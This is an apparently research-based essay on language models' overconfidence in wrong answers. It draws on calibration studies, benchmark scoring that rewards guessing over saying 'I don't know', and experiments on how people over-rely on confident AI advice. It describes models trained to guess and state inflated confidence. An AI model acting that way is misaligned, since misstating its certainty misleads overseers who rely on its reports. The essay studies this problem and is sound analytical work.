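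The stronger models scored worse because they raised their upper estimates to keep up with fast growth, and those estimates were far too high when growth stopped. Suppose a weak model's 90th percentile for an outbreak is 600 cases and a strong model's is 2,000. The penalty for this percentile is a tenth of any overshoot or nine tenths of any undershoot. If the outbreak stops at 200 cases, the penalty is 40 points for the weak model and 180 for the strong one. If it reaches 1,500, the penalties are 810 and 50. The strong model has the worse average penalty for this percentile only if more than about 84% of outbreaks stop at 200 cases and the rest reach 1,500.

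When Merrill and colleagues converted the game forecasts into yes-or-no predictions about whether a value would pass a threshold, stronger models did better again, with a correlation of +0.50. A firm that judged models only on yes-or-no questions would miss the problem. The errors can also be enormous. When forecasting Brazil's late-1980s hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, giving middle estimates about seven million times too high.

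The main tests gave models unlabelled numbers, which an analyst would rarely do. When the researchers named the country and start date for COVID-19 data, stronger models did better than weaker ones instead of worse, but naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation data. The study is therefore weak evidence for premise 1. It is more relevant to premise 4, because it suggests that a stronger model's errors can be larger even when the model isn't more confident.

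### What accuracy leaves unexplained

These studies don't support premise 1 as a general rule. The large open models were usually about as confident as the small ones in the mistakes they shared, and in one case clearly less confident. Qwen3-32B's confidence in its wrong answers rose sharply when it reasoned for longer, but confidence in wrong answers fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also varied widely among models of similar accuracy, so a model's design, training and task probably matter more than capability alone.

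None of the studies is a clean test. The comparisons that control for accuracy use older open models, because researchers can run them in matched pairs and read their internal probabilities. Closed models might behave differently. The tests of leading models use few questions, and the tasks range from searching documents to guessing ages. Some of the differences in the studies' results surely come from the tasks, since reasoning models that were well calibrated on LifeEval did no better than others at predicting their success on software tasks.

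The studies also give little reason to expect confident errors to disappear by themselves as models improve. In most of the matched comparisons of small and large models, much of the apparent gain in calibration came from the larger model being right more often. That reduces the number of confident errors an overseer faces, but not necessarily the share of errors that are confident. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the larger Qwen2.5 model was wrong on 28% of questions and the smaller one on 51%. If both were confident in 80% of their errors, 1,000 answers would contain about 227 confident errors from the larger model and 408 from the smaller one. An overseer who skipped confident answers would miss 80% of the errors from either model.

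## What training does to guessing and to stated confidence

Models of similar accuracy can differ widely in how much confidence they express in their wrong answers, so something besides capability must affect stated confidence. Training is a likely cause. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which tends to leave its internal probabilities fairly well calibrated. In post-training, developers then adjust the model using examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and rewards for solving problems. This usually makes the model more accurate but often worsens its calibration.

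Pretraining helps calibration because of how it scores predictions. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose there are two possible next tokens and the first is right 60% of the time. A model that gives it 80% has an average penalty of −0.6 ln 0.8 − 0.4 ln 0.2, or 0.78. A model that gives it 60% has a penalty of 0.67, the lowest possible, so training pushes the probability toward 60%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalize this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They also reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards.

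Even a well-calibrated pretrained model makes errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it failed to learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

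### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading guide may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

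Suppose two models have learned the answers to the same 600 of 1,000 questions. On the other 400, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 40 right and 360 wrong. The second scores 64% and the first 60%, so a company that picks the version with the higher score will pick the one that guesses. Because a model's score rises both when it learns more and when it guesses instead of responding "I don't know", a more capable model may not express its uncertainty more honestly.

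A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero only when

p > k/(1 + k)

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing always raises the expected score. With a penalty of 1 point, it does so only when confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. The second model's guesses are right only 10% of the time, so with any penalty above a ninth of a point, guessing would lower its expected score. With a penalty of 1, the second model would score 280 points and the first 600.

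Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the main tests and stating a confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t). Their paper pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. Stating the threshold matters because users may differ in how cautious they need a model to be. A model given the threshold can adapt to it, and testers can then check whether it answers only when its confidence is above the threshold.

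The grading argument is about incentives, and it doesn't measure how much guessing the tests actually cause. It also concerns whether a model answers, whereas premise 1 is about how sure the model says it is. A model could guess and mark the guess "10%" without losing a point. The argument therefore better explains why models give unhedged wrong answers than why they mark wrong answers "95%".

### How often leading models guess

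The testing company Artificial Analysis built a benchmark that penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answered from memory, with no search tools. The instructions told them to answer only if they were confident, because declining was better than being wrong. A separate model graded each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

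The benchmark's hallucination rate is

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, and is easy to mistake for the share of all its answers that are wrong. The benchmark also has a net score, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, so a guess raises the net score on average only if it is more likely right than wrong. At launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

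Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on this version aren't comparable with scores on the earlier one. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

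Fable 5.1's hallucination rate can be calculated from its net score of 46 (right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions). It got 68 right, so it must have given 22 wrong answers, which is 69% of the 32 questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a similar rate, 72.6%, for the same model on the original version of the test.

The same arithmetic gives approximate figures for two Gemini models. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Argon's net score was no higher than Fable's 46, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

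| Version 1.1, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 | about 5 | about 36 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48 | 2 to 4 | at least 50 | 4% |

Carbon gave about 9 fewer right answers than Fable and 17 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon made even fewer errors, but it failed to give a full answer at least half the time.

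A highly capable model can decline often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon the same score as GPT-6 Astra on an index that combines many tests, and credited part of Argon's improvement to fewer hallucinations. A low hallucination rate isn't evidence of capability, though, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On the original version, Artificial Analysis at one point listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

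### Why the rate can rise without more errors

The hallucination rate leaves out right answers, so its denominator shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Results from the original version show how much this matters:

| Original version | Right per 100 | Not right per 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 84 | 26% | 22 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 61 | 81% | 49 |
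| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 35 | 64% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 33 | 73% | 24 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 gave the same number of wrong answers, but Fable 5's rate was more than twice as high. The best accuracy on this version rose from 39% in November 2025 to 57% in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first, and then to 67% with Fable 5.1. A model that gave 22 wrong answers per 100 questions at each of these accuracy levels would have had rates of 36%, 51% and 67%.

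Learning a new fact can even make the hallucination rate worse. In version 1.1, Fable 5.1 declines or gets partly right ten questions per 100. If it learned the answer to one of them, it would have 69 right answers and still 22 wrong ones, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%. The company's overall index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 100% minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so the benchmark's contribution to the index would fall slightly, from 8.36 points to 8.35.

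An overseer deciding whether to accept an answer needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong. Excluding partly right answers, 58% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers were wrong (22 of every 38), compared with 26% of Fable 5.1's (24 of every 91). By this measure, Fable's answers are much safer to accept. The hallucination rate is more useful for judging whether a model admits when it doesn't know.

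The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is a small example of the incentive to guess. Per 1,000 questions, the newer model gave about 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, so its accuracy rose while its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) stayed level. The upgrade made the model worse at this kind of question for users who lose more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one, even though a test that reports only accuracy would have shown an improvement.

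### How preferences and rewards can raise confidence

Many companies also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. The company then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) summarises earlier work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

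Even a small preference of this kind rewards the model for sounding sure every time. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a confident tone adds 0.2. On a question the model has a 50% chance of getting right, it earns 0.7 on average if it sounds sure and 0.5 if it sounds doubtful. The advantage is the same 0.2 on every question, including those it is almost certain to get wrong, and the model can gain it without learning anything. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also describe "preference collapse", in which training concentrates the model's probability on the preferred answer and leaves little for alternatives that might be correct.

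Rewards for solving problems can have a similar effect. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, the model isn't penalized for stating 99% confidence in every answer. *Position* (2026) cites two studies in which reinforcement learning made calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that models trained on human preferences may also adjust their confidence to agree with what the user believes.

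Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the overall effect of post-training on six open models by comparing each pretrained model with its finished chat version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each pair of figures in the table shows values before and after post-training, and ECE is in percentage points.

| | Accuracy | ECE of token probabilities | ECE of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
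| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 6.6 → 16.7 | 34.8 → 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 5.7 → 10.9 | 17.3 → 41.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 4.3 → 24.2 | 45.4 → 65.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 4.0 → 13.7 | 40.4 → 67.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 6.2 → 42.1 | 45.6 → 71.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 10.3 → 24.5 | 52.1 → 67.7 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. The calibration of token probabilities worsened less in the larger model of each pair, though part of that difference may come from the larger models being right more often. The calibration of stated percentages, which are what overseers see, showed no consistent relationship with size. It worsened more in the larger Llama and Qwen models than in the smaller ones, but less in the larger Gemma model.

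The stated percentages look extremely bad partly because of how the researchers collected them. They presented each of the four options as the model's answer and asked the model how likely it was to be right. Three of the four are always wrong, so a model that is usually confident in whatever answer it seems to have given will have a very high ECE. These figures can't be compared with those from studies that ask only about the answer a model chose.

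### Longer reasoning

Post-training also teaches many models to reason at length before they answer, and the evidence on how this affects stated confidence is mixed. Reasoning made Qwen3-32B much more confident in the factual mistakes it repeated. But on LifeEval, reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty far better than chat models did.

The kind of question may explain the difference. Reasoning can expose a mistake when the model can check its own steps. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and, answering directly, said 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and found the one D. A model that misremembers a date has no comparable steps to check. More reasoning may then only produce more arguments for the wrong date, and the model states its confidence after reading them. If this is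 right, an overseer has more reason to trust confidence that follows a long calculation than confidence that follows a long discussion of a remembered fact. The studies cited here can't confirm this, because they differ in their models as well as their questions.

### What stated confidence tracks

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence is an estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, answered multiple-choice questions and then rated their confidence. Kumaran later showed each model its answer and asked it either to commit to the answer, which would then go to an imaginary user, or to replace it with "I don't know". The models didn't know about this choice when they gave their ratings.

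Stated confidence only weakly predicted whether answers were right, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68. It was better at predicting which answers the models would commit to. The AUROC for commitment was typically higher than the AUROC for correctness by 0.20 for numerical ratings and 0.13 for verbal labels, but by only 0.02 for token probabilities, which Kumaran adjusted to be calibrated. The token probabilities were also better at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.62 to 0.80), and the ratings added almost nothing once these probabilities were taken into account. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted commitment better than correctness.

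A simpler explanation for part of this is that a model estimates its chance of being right, states that estimate and commits whenever it exceeds some cutoff. Its stated confidence would then predict its decisions better than it predicted correct answers, even if that confidence were only an estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted commitment but barely predicted correctness. Random noise that affected both the stated confidence and the decision might produce a similar result, but an overseer could learn no more about the answer from noise than from commitment.

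Kumaran also examined the internal activity of two of the models. In both, the activity before the model was asked whether to commit to its answer already indicated what it would decide. Changing Gemma 4's activity along a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often it abstained. The much smaller models that Ghosh and colleagues tested showed almost no link between their stated confidence and their choice to answer or pass. The link may therefore appear only in larger models, or only when a model can see the answer it has given.

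If stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer, the grading argument may apply to it after all. Tests that never reward "I don't know" favour models that commit, and training models to commit could raise the confidence they state, even though no test scores that number. This would help explain why a model can become more accurate and also state more confidence in its errors. It is a hypothesis, since none of these studies varied the grading and measured the effect on stated confidence.

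Models also report higher confidence in answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each chat model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as the user's. Confidence averaged 18 points higher for the model's "own" answer when models stated a percentage and 27 points higher when they chose a verbal label. The effect on percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. The same tendency may have contributed to Claude Sonnet 4's very high confidence in false answers in the study by Michael and colleagues, which presented those answers as the model's earlier work.

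An overseer can use this finding by pasting an answer into a new conversation, presenting it as their own and asking how likely it is to be right. In the experiment, this method reduced the ECE of stated percentages by an average of 18 points. But the published averages combine right and wrong options, so they don't show whether the method also improves discrimination.

### Training models to state calibrated confidence

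A company can reward accurate confidence directly, for example by giving a point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If its stated confidence is 95%, the average deduction is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95², or 0.36. If its stated confidence is 60%, the average deduction is 0.24, the smallest possible.

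This reward encourages a model to state its confidence honestly but doesn't teach it to abstain. A model that states its true chance p of being right earns an average reward of p − p(1 − p), which equals p². Since p² is never negative, answering always does at least as well as a refusal that earns zero. A model trained this way should keep guessing but give its guesses low confidence. That is enough for an overseer who reads the confidence figures, but it doesn't help one who sees only the answers.

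Calibration training can lower a model's stated confidence in many of its errors. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after such training, a model gave low confidence to most of its errors, with no loss of reasoning accuracy. The model also stated lower confidence in its correct answers, so an overseer who checks every answer below a fixed confidence cutoff would have more correct answers to check.

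The choice of training examples can decide whether training a model to state its confidence works. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) had the small model Gemma 3 4B answer each training question ten times, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan kept only questions where the most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on false statements. This version failed, and only a version devised after the results came in did better. The filter may have been part of the problem, because it removed the questions the model usually got wrong, which could have taught it to state low confidence in its most common answer.

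### Errors a model makes every time

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models, each together with a simple readout of its internal activity, to predict their chance of answering a question correctly before they answered it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. Before this calibration training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. Afterward, the readout's correlation was 0.73, though some of that gain may come from using a readout instead of asking the model for a number.

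The researchers then compared the trained confidence with two quantities. One was accuracy, the probability the model gave to the right option. The other was consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option:

consistency = 1 − H/log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are spread evenly. Consistency is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. It takes no account of which option is right, as three cases with four options show:

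| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25% on every option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Confidence based on how consistently a model gives the same answer will be low when the model is guessing at random, which is useful. But it will be just as high for a wrong answer the model gives every time as for a correct one.

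On unfamiliar subjects, a model's trained confidence largely followed how consistently it gave the same answer. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although it did worse than that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. But when Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence went back to following consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

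The researchers suggest that a model can detect how settled its answer is on any subject, but must learn subject by subject where it tends to be wrong. A false belief picked up from training text can be as settled as a true one. In that case, the model has no internal sign of the error that calibration training could teach it to report. The study used small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning, so larger models that can check their work may do better.

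Greater capability helps by making a model's consistent answers right more often, so that consistency better predicts accuracy. But the errors the model repeats every time can still become a larger share of all its errors, as with Koriat's misleading questions. Suppose a weak model makes 300 errors in 1,000 answers on an unfamiliar subject. When asked again, it changes its answer on 250 of them and repeats the other 50 every time. A stronger model makes 100 errors and repeats 40 of them every time. If calibration training lowers confidence only where a model's answers vary, confident errors fall from 50 to 40, but their share of all errors rises from 17% to 40%.

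## How people use the confidence of an adviser

Premise 2 is that overseers trust a model's confident answers more than the accuracy of those answers justifies. Showing that overseers trust confident answers more than tentative ones isn't enough to establish this, because they often should.

Psychologists began by studying how people use the confidence of human advisers. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. Students in all three experiments tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Price and Stone attribute this to a "confidence heuristic", the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

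Suppose two advisers each predict the direction of ten stocks and each get seven right, but one always states 70% confidence and the other 95%. The second adviser has the worse Brier score (0.27 against 0.21). A client who chooses the second adviser gets the same number of correct predictions but expects nine or ten instead of seven.

### When confidence is a fair cue

Relying on confidence is reasonable when it tends to go with accuracy. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, more confident forecasts were generally right more often, so someone with no other information should have preferred the more confident of two forecasts. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that confidence and accuracy were also correlated in many earlier experiments on advice, so people who followed confident advisers may have been acting sensibly. In some of those experiments,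 advisers earned more when their listeners were right, and both sides knew it. Many professional advisers, by contrast, earn money whenever clients take their advice, good or bad, which gives them a reason to sound surer than they are.

Eyewitness evidence shows how confidence can become misleading. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that a witness's confidence at the first identification is a good guide to accuracy if the police run the lineup properly. A proper lineup places one suspect among people known to be innocent, so a witness who guesses will probably pick one of the others. In the past, an officer might have shown an unsure witness a lineup made up entirely of suspects, then told the witness that the choice was clearly right. The witness would sound more confident the next time, and the jury would hear only that inflated confidence.

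Training that rewards a confident tone can similarly inflate a model's confidence. An overseer who reads only the finished answers is in much the same position as the jury.

### What happens when errors come to light

People do penalise confidence when they see that it was misplaced. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments that tested this, as described in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007). In one, 48 students read a courtroom transcript in which a key witness was either certain or unsure, and in some versions got the time of a theft wrong. Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one when the witness made no error, but less credible when the witness got the time wrong. An unsure prosecution witness who made the error was as likely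 to produce a guilty verdict as a certain witness who made none.

In the other experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident witness more at first, but believed the unsure one more after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. These mistakes weren't about the accident, so people seem to have used them to judge how far to trust each witness's confidence in general. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reached a similar conclusion in 2008, that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence of how well the two match.

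Sah and colleagues asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen full-body pictures and who named a ten-pound range for each stranger. This advice could help participants win prizes. Confident advisers averaged 95% confidence, and unsure advisers averaged 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong by at least two ranges, and participants saw the true weight each time.

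Participants rated the confident but inaccurate adviser as the least credible (2.23, compared with 2.84 for the unsure but inaccurate one). They rated the confident accurate adviser above the unsure accurate one (4.00, compared with 3.67). But the advisers' confidence made no clear difference to how closely people followed them. On five more photographs, with no confidence figures or feedback, participants moved their estimates 84% of the way toward the advice of a previously accurate adviser, and still moved 54% of the way toward the advice of one that had given five wrong answers in a row.

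### When checking has a price

An overseer rarely learns the right answer without effort or expense. In their second study, Sah and colleagues gave 377 people five photographs each. Some people got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some got none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. They could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

People who got no feedback moved 93% of the way toward a confident adviser and 60% of the way toward an unsure one. They rated a confident, accurate adviser much lower than people with free feedback did (3.54 against 4.41), but followed the advice about as closely. Similarly, an overseer who claims to be sceptical of a model's confidence may still act on it.

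When people had to pay for feedback, they were less likely to check a confident adviser than an unsure one. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. On average, people with a confident adviser bought it for 13% of the photographs, and people with an unsure one for 32%. The adviser's accuracy did not affect how often people bought feedback. People who didn't buy any moved 83% of the way toward confident advice and 42% of the way toward unsure advice. Among people who did buy feedback, the adviser's confidence had no effect on how far they moved, although these people may have been more careful to begin with.

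Declining to pay for feedback would have been reasonable if the adviser really had been right 95% of the time, since feedback cost half of what a photograph could earn and checking such an adviser teaches little. The mistake was to assume that the stated 95% was accurate. This mistake is also less likely to be corrected, because people who check a confident adviser less often are less likely to discover its overconfidence and penalize the adviser for it.

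### How people read a model's wording

Language models can convey much less of their uncertainty to readers than they compute internally. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

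In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, they overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities.

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. The 179 participants were less confident in answers that expressed more doubt. They were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of certainty. A model that writes more could therefore gain trust without being more accurate or expressing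 more confidence.

The researchers then kept only the cases where the confidence of the wording happened to match the model's token probabilities. In those cases, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct, which suggests that much of the problem comes from what models write rather than how people read it. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to correct the model, and when they overruled it they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Better wording helps overseers only if they can check the doubtful answers.

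In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often models' confidently worded answers are wrong. They had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer exam questions in five languages, using phrases that expressed certainty or doubt. On average, 15% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one.

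The researchers then showed difficult geography questions, half of them in English, to 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw only the opening words of a response, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. On average, they relied on strongly worded responses 65% of the time, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely even more on plain answers, which express neither certainty nor doubt.

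To estimate how often people would accept a wrong answer, the researchers multiplied reliance by the error rate. These are the figures for English:

| | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Reliance on strong wording | Strongly worded answers both wrong and relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 66% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 66% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 66% | 25% |

Relying on 65% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers may not be too much, since 85% of them are right. Suppose looking up an answer takes one minute and using a wrong one wastes five. Accepting an answer with a 15% chance of being wrong then wastes 45 seconds on average, which is less time than looking it up would take. With a 49% chance of being wrong, accepting it wastes nearly two and a half minutes on average, so the overseer should check. How much an overseer should rely on strongly worded answers can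 therefore depend on how capable the model is.

The table gives the same reliance for every model because the participants didn't know which model had written the responses, so it can't show whether people would rely more on a stronger model. The multiplication also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, and it combines error rates on exam questions with reliance on geography questions.

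Adding more hedges may not solve the problem. In Japanese, where speakers customarily hedge more, 59% of the phrases GPT-4o used to indicate its level of confidence expressed doubt. But participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, perhaps because a routine "I think" conveys little doubt.

### When the advice is wrong

People who get an answer from an AI may stop admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

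In the first experiment, people without access to the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. A repeat of the experiment used prerecorded answers, because the live model had sometimes failed to respond, and the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the groups who weren't paid for accuracy, access to the AI reduced the share of questions people got right from 27.5% to 9.2%. People must therefore have given up some correct answers of their own. This is unusual, since people typically move only about a third of the way toward someone else's advice.

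One experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence. Half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with nothing gained or lost for declining:

| | Declined to answer | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, unpaid | 17% | 28% | 30% |
| No AI, paid | 21% | 33% | 38% |
| AI available, unpaid | 1% | 10% | 76% |
| AI available, paid | 2% | 17% | 74% |

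Without the AI, people's average confidence was within about 5 points of their accuracy. With it, they were overconfident by 66 points if unpaid and 57 if paid. The payment rule made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, so the people with AI were mostly acting in line with their beliefs, which the AI had changed. The averages imply that paid participants with AI lost about 6 cents per question and those without it lost about 1 cent, while declining every question would have lost them nothing.

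Payment made people more careful. They consulted the AI on fewer questions (4.9 out of six, down from 5.4) and got more right. In the next experiment, a reminder of the payment rule before every question raised the share of questions that people with AI declined to answer from 2% to 8%. But people without AI declined to answer 41% of questions under the same rule. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

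The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so these experiments show how people follow errors but don't measure how often errors occur. The researchers report that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one. People would benefit from following an AI that is usually right. The experiments also didn't compare confident advice with hedged advice, so having any answer at hand could have produced the effect. The experiments are strong evidence that people trust wrong answers, but weaker evidence that confident wording is the reason.

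AI can also mislead people with some training in a subject. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to see correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and the students' confidence was not reliably higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones. Correct explanations produced no significant improvement.

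### How trust falls and recovers

When people learn quickly that a confident answer was wrong, they can become too distrustful. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a 60-round betting game. In each round, people saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then learned whether it was. The questions were fictional, so people had to rely mainly on the AI's stated confidence.

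One group saw five confident errors in a row after ten ordinary rounds. When the AI went back to its earlier behaviour, this group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for a group that saw no such errors. They judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, while the other group did so 89% of the time. After the errors, they earned 4.0 cents per round instead of the other group's 5.2. Five correct answers given with low confidence reduced earnings slightly less, to 4.2 cents.

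The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet after round 40 (cents) | Correct judgments, up to round 40 | Correct judgments, after round 40 | Earnings per round after the errors (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% | 3.7 |
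| 9 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% | 2.9 |

A single error had no statistically clear effect on bets. After five or more errors, people gradually got better at judging the AI's answers, but they still bet less than people who had seen no errors. Their distrust cost them money, because the AI's confidence was once again a good indication of whether its answers were right.

The game may exaggerate the loss of trust. In its ordinary rounds, every answer given with confidence above 55% was right, so the confident errors broke a pattern that had always held. Someone used to occasional confident errors might react less to a few more. The players also learned within seconds whether an answer was right, which overseers rarely do.

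*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people who learned the outcomes of their predictions generally trusted an accurate system more over time, but trusted it less right after following its advice made a prediction worse. That loss of trust was associated with larger errors on the next task.

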